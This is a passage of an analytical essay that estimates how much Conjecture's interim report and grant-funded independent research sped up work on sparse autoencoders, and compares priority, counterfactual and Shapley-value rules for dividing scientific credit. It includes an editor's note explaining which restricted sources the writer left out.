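Anthropic's team may have lost more time by starting on the wrong problem. In notes from January 2024, the team says it began with networks of one to three layers, with 16 to 64 neurons each, that classify handwritten digits. The researchers expected these to be easier than language models, found them harder, and eventually switched. Conjecture had gone straight to a language model in December 2022, and its example could have encouraged the switch, but the only reason the team gives is that the digit networks were difficult.

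Bricken said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that the interpretability team had five people when he joined, and that many ideas were "floating around" that somebody needed to carry out. He had met Tristan Hume by chance at a conference and sent him drafts of a paper on sparsity, which led to his residency at Anthropic. He thought he would probably have applied without that meeting, but at least a year later. If so, the meeting brought the main advocate of autoencoders to Anthropic a year early, which is three times the top of Sharkey's range. His colleagues might have done the same work without him. Patel, the podcast's host, remarked that people attribute their own careers to luck but think other people's were bound to happen.

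If Anthropic's team had plenty of ideas and too few people to test them, another idea from outside was of little use. Evidence that one of the ideas worked was more helpful, because the team could use it to decide what to work on. Conjecture's synthetic result was evidence of this kind, and it is the best argument that Conjecture's report influenced Anthropic. But the team ran its own synthetic tests and would probably have gained the same confidence later.

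The MMCS metric saved much less time. It takes only a few lines of code, and any team could have written a substitute in a day or so. It was also of limited use for the October paper, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features.

### Effects on everyone else

The other independent work depended more directly on the report. Cunningham and colleagues describe their autoencoders as building on Sharkey's. Without the report, they might have taken up the idea from Anthropic's May 2023 notes or waited for its October paper.

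The Pythia group's public code appeared in June and Anthropic's paper in October, so the code gave anyone who would otherwise have waited for Anthropic a head start of at most about four months. Nanda released training code with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* soon after Anthropic's paper, so outsiders would have had a public version anyway. Some later researchers used the same model as the Pythia group. In April 2024, Anthropic's team recommended *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and others trained autoencoders on a six-layer Pythia model with 70 million parameters and used the features to trace how it did several language tasks. They may have picked this model because of the earlier work, or just because it was small and public.

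The Pythia paper also showed that the method worked on models with several layers, which Anthropic's October paper could not show. By January 2024, Anthropic's researchers had found interpretable features in an eight-layer model, and they called this consistent with Logan Riggs Smith's result on six layers. They also had preliminary features from models with billions of parameters. The outside result may have made the investment easier to justify, but Anthropic could have got the same evidence itself within about three months.

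The independent work also trained people. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024) reports Linchuan Zhang's belief that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whose work on sparse autoencoders the fund had supported. Hoagy Cunningham is the clearest case. By April 2024 he was helping to write Anthropic's notes on research by other groups. In January 2025 he was second of the six authors on Anthropic's updated instructions for training autoencoders, which the team offered as a starting point for groups outside the company.

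Anthropic's interpretability team hired ten people in 2023 and kept hiring in 2024, so it would presumably have hired somebody else if he hadn't joined. His move therefore probably saved the team only the few months that person would have needed to learn to train autoencoders. But outside groups lost one of the few people who already knew how.

### Readers who were put off

The interim report may also have slowed some people down. It warned that the method could be very expensive, based on a tentative estimate that a small model had more than 100,000 features. A reader who believed the estimate had good reason to work on something else. Nobody knows how many readers did so, because people rarely announce projects they decide not to start.

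Anthropic and Cunningham's group went ahead despite the warning. Conjecture's slides of April 2023 gave a far lower estimate for a smaller model, but for more than four months the first figure had been the only one available.

### A rough calculation

The expected time the report saved Anthropic is the chance that it changed Anthropic's choice, multiplied by the delay that would otherwise have followed. That choice includes sticking with autoencoders when they proved fragile. For everyone else, the estimate is the length of their head start multiplied by the share of the agenda's progress that depended on it.

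| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing Anthropic's choice | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Delay otherwise, in months | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Effect through Anthropic, in months** | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Head start for everyone else, in months | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of progress that depended on it | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| **Effect through everyone else, in months** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Total, in months** | 0.15 | 0.7 | 3 |

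In the low case, Anthropic was already moving toward autoencoders and would have adopted them at most a month later without the report. In the high case, the report was as likely as not to have been decisive, and without it the team would have lost about the time between its May notes and its October paper. In the middle case, the report played a real but minor part. Two months seems a reasonable estimate of the delay because training on billions of activations would soon have exposed the limits of the classical algorithms.

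The shares for everyone else are low because few outsiders used autoencoders before October 2023. By Anthropic's count in April 2024, its team had 17 of perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. About two thirds of the field worked outside the company, but many of them on other topics.

The middle total is about three weeks, but it is sensitive to the first row. If Anthropic had a working autoencoder before it saw the report, a 5% chance is more realistic there than 20%, and the total falls to 0.4 months, three quarters of it from the effect on everyone else. The table also leaves out the extra time outsiders would have waited if Anthropic had published later, which adds another half month to the high case.

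The table also doesn't subtract anything for readers discouraged by the warning. In the low case, the gain would be cancelled if the warning delayed people responsible for 10% of the agenda's progress by a month and a half. In the middle case, the delay would have to be seven months, which is hard to believe given how soon other groups published good results.

The totals fall within Sharkey's range, but they don't confirm it independently, because the inputs are guesses made with his figure in mind. The calculation does suggest that the top of his range is unlikely, since the total reaches four months only if nearly every assumption favours the report.

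### Months and person-months

The independent work saved far less labour than the 35 person-months that come from multiplying three weeks by 50 positions. Researchers still had to train the autoencoders and study the features. They only did it sooner, and without the independent work they would have spent the intervening time on other useful problems.

The head count is also wrong for the period that matters, because Anthropic's team had 17 members in April 2024 but only five when Bricken joined. The report could have saved labour outright only by reducing the time spent on methods that the team later dropped. If five people would otherwise have spent two more months on those methods, and the report had a 20% chance of preventing this, the expected saving is two person-months.

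Having a tool earlier is valuable in itself if the tool is useful, and Anthropic was still calling autoencoders valuable in June 2026. But if Anthropic had to hire engineers before it could move to larger models, choosing the method three weeks sooner in 2023 would not have brought features from Claude 3 Sonnet three weeks sooner in 2024. The calculation measures the time saved in 2023, and the lasting gain may have been smaller.

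### What the grants bought

The Long-Term Future Fund did not pay for the interim report, which was Conjecture's work. Only the effect through everyone else should be weighed against the fund's grants, and even that effect depended on the report. The labour behind the Pythia paper would have cost about $80,000 at Riggs Smith's rate. On that basis, each month saved cost $800,000 in the low case, about $270,000 in the middle case and $80,000 in the high case.

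The cost would be higher if it included everything the fund gave these researchers. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund had paid Riggs Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or $160,000. The known grants to Cunningham and Ewart bring the total to $223,000, which nearly triples the cost per month. But some of that money paid for unrelated work, and some for work after the paper. Neither figure includes the donated computing.

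For comparison, 50 positions at Riggs Smith's rate would cost about $330,000 a month. By this standard, the $80,000 was very well spent in the high case, roughly worth it in the middle case and poor value in the low case. The standard is crude because large laboratories pay far more than $80,000 a year and many of the 50 people did not work on autoencoders.

Funders should be careful about generalizing from this case, which people are discussing only because it succeeded. Bergal and colleagues count 327 grants, totaling $12.16 million, that the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023. If only one of them had led to a success like this, that success would have cost closer to $12 million than to $80,000.

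With so many grants, one success is also weak evidence of how well the fund chooses. A skilled funder might have such a success with one grant in 50, and a poor one with one in 200. Over 327 grants, the skilled funder would almost certainly have at least one, but the poor funder would still have about an 81% chance.

Forecasts would be more informative, but the Long-Term Future Fund has few of them. In the discussion of its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a representative guessed that the fund's managers make explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Outsiders can't easily check the whole record, because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants.

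The fund can reasonably conclude that a few people on modest stipends did work that a leading laboratory took seriously, but not that it spotted sparse autoencoders early, since it funded that work by name only after the first replications were public. If anything, the case supports letting grantees change direction, but to find out how often that helps, the fund would have to follow up a random sample of its grants, including unsuccessful ones.

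<!-- Note for the editor: S6 and two of the background pages are again copies of the interim report and its comment thread, which the tool refused earlier ("not to be used", not to be sought elsewhere). I have seen nothing that lifts this, so I did not draw on them. Sharkey's estimate and the existence of the cost warning come from your brief. Left out as a result: his own wording and reasons, his later view of the warning, and Hume's account of what Anthropic had tried by then. That account bears directly on the first row of the calculation, so please check the row against it if these copies may be used. -->

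## Rules for dividing the credit

People deserve credit for what they did, as well as for what would not have happened without them. So even if the independent work brought sparse autoencoders forward by only about three weeks, that alone doesn't mean it deserves little credit. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea of natural selection on his own, and this doesn't make Darwin's theory a smaller achievement.

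The right kind of credit depends on the decision it will inform. An employer considering whether to hire Hoagy Cunningham needs to know what he did, even if somebody else might have done it a month later. If a charity is deciding whether to fund similar work, it needs to know what its money would change.

Dividing credit is also separate from deciding how much credit a discovery deserves. *Credit for Making a Discovery* (2012) sets aside the importance of a discovery and considers only how collaborators should share the credit. Doubts about whether sparse autoencoders are useful reduce the total credit, but they don't show who should get the larger share.

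### Being first to publish

Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended this custom in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). On his account, rewards depend on achievement, not effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

Strevens argues that the rule spreads researchers over different approaches. Suppose one approach has a 60% chance of working and another has a 30% chance, and three equally good teams are already pursuing the more promising one. A fourth team would have a 15% chance of winning if it joined them, but a 30% chance if it tried the other approach alone. A rule that rewarded effort would not give the team this reason to try the less promising approach.

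The priority rule also encourages researchers to publish early, and outsiders can check the dates. Tristan Hume's team at Anthropic may have started on dictionary learning before Conjecture did, but it published nothing about it until May 2023. The rule gives no credit for any earlier, unpublished start. That is harsh on Hume, but other researchers could not build on work they had never seen.

The difficulty is deciding what the discovery was:

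| What counts as the discovery | Date | Who was first |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a transformer's activations into sparse, readable factors | 2021 | Yun and colleagues |
| Showing that a sparse autoencoder can recover known directions in superposition | December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge |
| Using one to find readable features in a public language model | July 2023 | Riggs Smith, then the rest of Cunningham's group |
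| Doing the same in a production model | May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues |

All four are reasonable descriptions, but each gives the credit to different work. Someone who thinks the idea was the hard part will credit the work of 2021 or the sparse word vectors of 2015, while someone who doubted that the method would work on a useful model will credit the work of 2024. The priority rule cannot settle this, because it applies only once people agree on what the discovery was. Older sciences have the same problem. *The Change Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* uses the expanding universe as its case study because scholars still disagree about how to divide the credit for discovering it.

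The rule is also less strict in practice than in theory. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists lose by coming second in structural biology, where researchers must upload a protein's structure to a database before they publish. The database keeps the structure hidden for some months, which let Hill and Stein find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished work on the same structure before any of them had published.

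The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, which is 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap came from the journals the papers appeared in, since it shrank to 4% after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected a much larger gap, guessing on average that the loser would get 59% fewer citations.

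The split of citations depended on the laboratories' reputations. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one took 65% of the citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it took only 46%, so the well-known one still received more. Losing also reduced citations to newcomers' later work by 34%, compared with 16% for veterans.

These percentages don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders. A protein has one correct shape, and the teams in the study mostly didn't know about each other, whereas Conjecture and Anthropic published ten months apart, tested different things and had commented on each other's work. But the effect of reputation gives reason to expect that a start-up or a few researchers on grants would get less than the usual reward for being first.

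Strevens's argument works best when a second success adds little to the first. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that findings often fail to replicate, so a second success can be valuable, and the priority rule discourages people from attempting one. The objection is strong here because Robert Huben's team and Anthropic used different models and methods, so each result made the other more believable. Huben wrote that the overlap between their work served "as a form of replication". If all the credit went to the first paper, the later one would count as wasted effort.

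### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contributor. The best argument for it is that a funder trying to do the most good with its next grant should care about what the grant would change, however impressive the work is.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a reason to expect that difference to be small. He collected 264 cases of multiple discovery, in which people found the same thing independently, and argued in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the passage and gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently.

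Merton thought the discoveries that needed explaining were those made only once. His explanation, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises it, was that somebody else would have made them if the first discoverer had not got there sooner. Part of his evidence was scientists' anxiety about priority, since they would have little to fear if nobody else were close. His argument is persuasive for problems that many people are working on, but it is hard to test for any one discovery, because others usually stop pursuing it once it has been published.

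The commenter who called sparse autoencoders a multiple discovery thought that many teams were racing for "low-hanging fruit" and that no single team was essential. He was thinking more about slowing AI research down than about credit, and on this view slowing it down would require stopping every team. But Huben wrote that both teams followed the lead of Conjecture's interim report. If so, this was not a multiple discovery in Merton's strict sense, which requires the discoverers to work independently.

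If the independent work deserves less credit because Anthropic would have done it anyway, as the commenter argues, then much of Anthropic's work deserves less credit for the same reason. Researchers would still have had readable features from Pythia without Anthropic's paper of October 2023, though not the tests that made them convincing. If Anthropic had not published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, they would have had OpenAI's from GPT-4 within weeks.

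Anthropic's largest counterfactual contribution may have been "Toy Models of Superposition", published in September 2022. Templeton and colleagues write that this paper triggered the efforts to decode superposition with dictionary learning. They work for Anthropic and so have an interest in the claim, but Conjecture's decision to work on superposition supports it. Academics had known the mathematics of dictionary learning for years without starting a comparable programme.

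The main objection to counterfactual credit is that it can leave nobody with credit for an important discovery. If two teams each do enough to make the discovery alone, removing either one would not prevent it, so neither gets any credit. The shares can also add up to more than the whole. If a discovery needs both a theorist and an experimenter, removing either one prevents it, so each can claim all of it. If one charity funded the theorist and another funded the experimenter, both could then report the whole discovery as their own result.

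### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953, avoids both problems. Imagine that the contributors join the project one at a time. Each gets credit for the amount by which the total rises when they join. That amount depends on who is already there, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For n contributors,

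φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. Pᵢ is the set of contributors who join before i, and v gives the value a set of contributors would produce.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the independent researchers alone would have produced 3 units of progress, the laboratory alone 10, and both together 11. If the independents join first, they add 3 and the laboratory adds 8. If the laboratory joins first, it adds 10 and the independents add 1. Averaged over the two orders, the independents get 2 and the laboratory gets 9. Counterfactual credit would give the independents 1 and the laboratory 8, leaving 2 of the 11 units unassigned.

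Now suppose either group alone would have produced the full 10 units. The group that joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5 on average across the two orders, while counterfactual credit is zero for both.

| Independents alone | Laboratory alone | Both | Counterfactual credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 and 8 | 2 and 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
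| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 1 and 11 | 0.5 and 10.5 |

The best argument for the Shapley value is that the shares always add up to the total and interchangeable contributors get equal shares. It also gives a team some credit for work that turned out to be redundant, which seems fair if the team could not have known it would be.

The row that fits sparse autoencoders again depends on what counts as the discovery. If it is finding readable features in a small language model, the row where either group was enough fits fairly well, because both groups found them within months of each other. The independents could not have found features in Claude on their own, because they had no access to the model.

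The last row shows how much the shares depend on what "alone" means. Removing Anthropic from history would also remove the toy-models paper, without which Conjecture might never have started. If the independents would then have produced nothing, their Shapley credit falls from 2 to 0.5, although they did the same work. Nobody can observe these alternative histories, so the shares are only as reliable as the guesses behind them.

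The result also depends on how one counts contributors. In the case where either group is enough, the independents get 5 units if they count as one contributor. If Conjecture and Cunningham's group count separately, and each could have produced the full 10 units, then three interchangeable contributors get 3.3 units each, and the independents together get 6.7 for the same research. Counting Yun and colleagues, or the funders, would change the shares again.

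A funder should also not use Shapley credit to decide what to pay for. In the case where either group alone is enough, the independents get 5 units of credit, but a grant to them would have added nothing if the laboratory was certain to succeed. In practice nobody could be certain, and if the laboratory had a 20% chance of giving up, the expected total would be 8 units without the independents and 10 with them. Supporting them would then add an expected 2 units. This is still counterfactual reasoning, but it uses what the funder could know at the time, so it is the better test of a grant made in 2022 or 2023, when even Anthropic doubted that autoencoders would work.

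### Making a result convincing or usable

The last rule gives the most credit to the people who convinced others of a result or enabled them to use it. An idea that nobody adopts does little good, however early it appears, so there is a case for rewarding the people who get others to adopt it.

*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) describes how this happened with a famous model of segregation named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which shows that mild preferences about neighbours can divide a whole city. James Sakoda had developed a more general model in a dissertation twenty years earlier, and published it in the same journal one issue before Schelling. But Schelling later wrote a book for a wide audience, and its readers could try the model on a table top and watch the segregation appear.

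Their example from physics is closer to the history of sparse autoencoders. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Her criticism had no impact. When John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, physicists already had a working theory of the kind von Neumann had ruled out, which made the point much easier to accept. Yun and colleagues were similarly early, publishing readable factors from a transformer about a year and a half before the toy-models paper gave many researchers a reason to want them.

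Under this rule Anthropic gets credit for its October 2023 paper, which was more convincing than anything before it because it included blind ratings, a test with shuffled weights and a second model. But Cunningham's group had already compared the method with others, which Anthropic did not do. The independent researchers also did more at first to make the method usable, because they released working code in June 2023 and studied a model that anyone could download. Neel Nanda then did the same for Anthropic's version.

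The main objection is that attention depends on connections and money as well as on the work. Rubin and Schneider simulated this with networks of 100 scientists, in which newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links. In the simulation, two scientists make the same discovery. One at a time, the others credit the same discoverer as the nearest colleague who already has an opinion. If two thirds of the network credits one discoverer, that scientist gets all the prestige.

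In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, better-connected scientists won more often. When they added a group that had entered the field later, members of the older group won 42% of contests against the newcomers and lost 17%, with the rest tied. The model has no differences in skill and no prejudice, so the gap came entirely from the network. Its rules are simple, but it describes a real risk in a field where Anthropic's team, by its own count in April 2024, held about a third of the full-time positions.

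4gravitons' *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (2024) argues that citing the original discoverer afterwards is a weak remedy for this kind of problem. The post recommends helping more people reach an audience through faster publication, careful online documentation and incentives that don't punish people when others take up their preliminary ideas. Conjecture's decision to publish unfinished work fits this advice well, as it got the interim report to the right readers within weeks.

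### How later papers cite the early work

Anthropic's paper of October 2023 said that Sharkey and his co-authors deserved credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders. Less than eight months later, Templeton and colleagues' paper on Claude 3 Sonnet did not include Sharkey's interim report among its 77 references. Its history of dictionary learning runs from Olshausen and Field through the studies of word vectors to Yun's 2021 work on transformers. It then skips to 2023 and credits both Bricken's and Cunningham's papers with showing that sparse autoencoders could extract readable features.

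This is generous to the academics, whose papers it says often "prefigured modern thinking on superposition", and to Cunningham's group, but a reader learns nothing about the first public test of the method on superposition. The omission does not look like an attempt to deny Sharkey credit, since the references include three later works that he co-wrote, among them the Pythia paper. Researchers often cite the most complete paper in a line of work and leave out the preliminary ones.

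Other groups' papers have divided the credit differently. Tang and colleagues cite only the Pythia paper when they introduce sparse autoencoders. They cite Bricken and colleagues for dead features and resampling, and Anthropic and OpenAI for success on the largest models. Barez and colleagues also cite the Pythia paper for the standard form of the method, including its loss, and trace the idea to the sparse coding of the 1990s. Their history cites the Pythia paper next to Anthropic's 2024 paper for extracting features from models with billions of parameters, although the largest model Cunningham's group studied had 410 million. They cite the paper under Cunningham's name and date it to 2024, though the version published that year lists Huben first.

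The clearest mistake is crediting Anthropic with the Pythia paper. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic moved beyond individual neurons in late 2023, and cites both the Pythia paper and Anthropic's own as evidence. Nobody who wrote the Pythia paper worked at Anthropic at the time. Cunningham joined the company later, which may explain the confusion. The survey then credits work from 2024 with extending the method to small models such as Pythia-70M, which Cunningham's group had already used. Its history omits the interim report and Yun's paper, though it doesn't claim to be exhaustive.

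The same survey names Anthropic and OpenAI together as the first groups to apply the method to their latest commercial models. Anthropic was first by a few weeks, so OpenAI would have received no credit under a strict priority rule. As in structural biology, a well-known laboratory lost little credit by coming a close second.

Four papers are too few to show how the whole field assigns credit, but they suggest that Anthropic's fame has not kept all the outside work from being credited. The Pythia paper has become a standard citation for the method. Conjecture's report has received less credit, probably because it was a preliminary post and Sharkey co-wrote a formal paper on the method nine months later. Raw citation counts would not correct for this, because the Pythia paper has two versions with different first authors, Anthropic published its 2023 paper in its own online journal, and databases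 of academic papers often leave out web posts.
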